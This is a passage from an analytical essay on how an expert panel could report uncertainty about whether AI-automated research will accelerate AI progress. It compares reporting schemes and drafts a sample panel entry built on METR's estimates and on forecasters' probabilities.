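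On the ignorance ladder, different parts of the question belong on different rungs. A panel could defend bounds for the recent speed-up, perhaps 1.1 to 3. For the coming year it might give only a sign, that progress will be faster than in 2024. Whether the pace will keep rising belongs under "ambiguous", with the arguments on both sides, and the effect on society probably under "effective ignorance". This is an honest description, but it discards the two sets of forecasts, so a finance ministry could not use it to calculate an expected cost.

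A range of 8 to 20 percent would keep the forecasts, but its ends come from two kinds of forecaster, not two models of research. A superforecaster might give 8 percent because chips are scarce, or because open-ended research is hard to automate. To report separate camps, the panel would have to ask its members which model they hold, what probability they give under it, and what would change their minds. Someone who believes in the loop should expect the speed to rise even if computing power for experiments grows at its old rate. Someone who expects a chip shortage should predict that the speed will level off in that case. Kapoor's group should change its view of automated research if expert reviewers begin to accept papers by AI agents. Reporting camps would show what the dispute is about and how it might end, but it would take more space and leave a minister to decide how much weight to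 give each camp.

The panel could build four scenarios by combining two uncertainties, whether research keeps accelerating and whether institutions adapt quickly. In one, AI improves explosively while hospitals and courts still work much as they do today. In another, research settles at double speed but firms reorganise within a few years, so workers feel the change sooner. The OECD's single scenario of accelerating progress does not separate these cases. But readers who give the four scenarios equal odds will put the chance of continued acceleration at 50 percent, well above the probability that either group of forecasters gave the six-years-in-two case.

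### The schemes side by side

| Scheme | Can it show rival structures? | Does it say what evidence would settle them? | Can two panels apply it alike? | Can lay readers understand it? | How fast can a panel update it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood term | No | No | Mostly, with the same scale and forecasts | Often not, though they think they do | Weeks, for a new survey |
| Confidence grade | No | No | Often not | Only roughly | Days, once members have read the evidence |
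| Pedigree table | Only if someone scores the assumptions | It shows which number to improve | Roughly, but not to the decimal | The words, but not the scores | Hours for one number |
| Ignorance ladder | Partly, as arguments on both sides | Only if the arguments mention it | Uncertain on the middle rungs | Yes | Days |
| Separate camps | Yes | Yes, if each camp names early signs | Only if they ask members the same questions | Yes, if they read all of it | Days for new evidence, weeks to ask members again |
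| Scenario set | Partly, as different outcomes | Only if the scenarios have dated markers | No, since each panel writes its own | Yes, but many assume equal odds | Months |

*The verdicts are judgements. No study has compared all six schemes on one question.*

Speed matters more for AI assessments than for climate assessments. METR's assessment came out on 5 November, the analysis of OpenAI's loss on 24 November and Tadepalli's objection on 28 November. The OECD published its scenarios about four months after their evidence cutoff, and by then software agents had overtaken some of them. A panel can rescore the 80 percent on the day someone publishes a better estimate, but that would not reopen the argument about what the number means.

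News reports can drop the limits of a careful finding within hours. On the day METR published its assessment, AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. But METR had estimated the rate of improvement on well-specified tasks, compared with a 19-month period. A reader could easily think that Anthropic now releases products twice as often.

No scheme does well in every column. The schemes that can show rival structures take the longest to read, and the shortest ones hide the disagreement. But a panel can use more than one, with grades for what has already happened and camps for what may happen next.

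### An entry that combines them

A panel of 40 members might print this:

> **Will AI that does AI research make progress accelerate?** This assessment covers evidence up to 5 December 2026 and should not be used after 5 March 2027. At one leading company, AI models have improved faster on well-specified tasks since October 2025 than in the 19 months before (high confidence). The best estimate is about twice as fast, with a plausible range of 1.1 to 3 times (medium confidence). We can't say how much of the speed-up AI caused. The published estimate of 80 percent is a judgement that outsiders cannot check, and allowing for extra computing power might reduce it to less than half. We give no joint probability that the pace will keep rising, because we disagree about how research works. Fourteen of us expect a feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up the making of better AI. Seventeen expect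 computing power and slow experiments to hold the pace at two or three times the old one. Nine expect AI to stay much weaker at open-ended research than at tasks with checkable answers. These numbers reflect the panel's membership and are not odds. Before most of this evidence existed, outside forecasters put the chance of six years of progress in two years at 20 percent (AI forecasting experts) and 8 percent (superforecasters). Some of us would change our minds if the pace passed three times the old one without extra computing power for experiments, if it stayed near twice the old one for another year, or if expert reviewers began to accept research papers by AI agents. Faster research need not mean equally fast changes in hospitals, schools or jobs, and we disagree about how quickly those will follow.

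*The numbers of members are invented.*

Most parts of the entry come from different schemes. The opening sentences use confidence grades. The remark that outsiders can't check the 80 percent is a verbal pedigree score, and the refusal to give a joint probability is a step down the ladder. The entry assigns no likelihood terms to the camps, but it gives the forecasts' numbers, so a reader who needs a probability can still use one of those and see where it came from.

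The entry is still about 300 words long, and the UN panel would need dozens like it. An official with room for one line will copy the first line, or the 20 percent figure, and leave out the sentence about disagreement. Putting the disagreement first would help, but the official would find no answer in the opening line and might look elsewhere for one.

The estimate also depends heavily on METR, which measured the speed-up at Anthropic and also analysed OpenAI's loss data. METR says that willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of METR's Anthropic team had declined a job offer from the company, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. None of this suggests that the estimate is wrong. But the panel bases its "high confidence" grade partly on trust, which it would hesitate to do in a field where several laboratories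 can repeat a measurement.

The early signs are hard to interpret in practice because only the companies know how much computing power they give to experiments. Without that figure, a tripled pace could mean a strong loop or a very large purchase of chips. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion. A panel could ask companies to report experimental computing power in confidence, though Anthropic's redactions suggest the panel might then be unable to publish some of its reasoning. The index of test scores is also becoming less informative, because models already score close to full marks on many of Anthropic's tests.

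If the entry expires before the panel has replaced it, careful officials will have nothing to cite in March, and others will go on quoting December's numbers. An earlier expiry date would keep the entry accurate but require members to meet almost every month. In practice a few staff would do the updating, and members' names would appear on counts and grades they had not discussed.

Finally, the entry lists only models that someone on the panel holds. It omits the possibility that much of the recent speed-up is a recovery from earlier mistakes, which is gw's explanation of OpenAI's data and one of the columns in the invented example. If that is right, progress could slow within months even without a chip shortage. The panel could add this model and mark it "held by no member", but it would probably find such models only by asking outsiders what it had left out.
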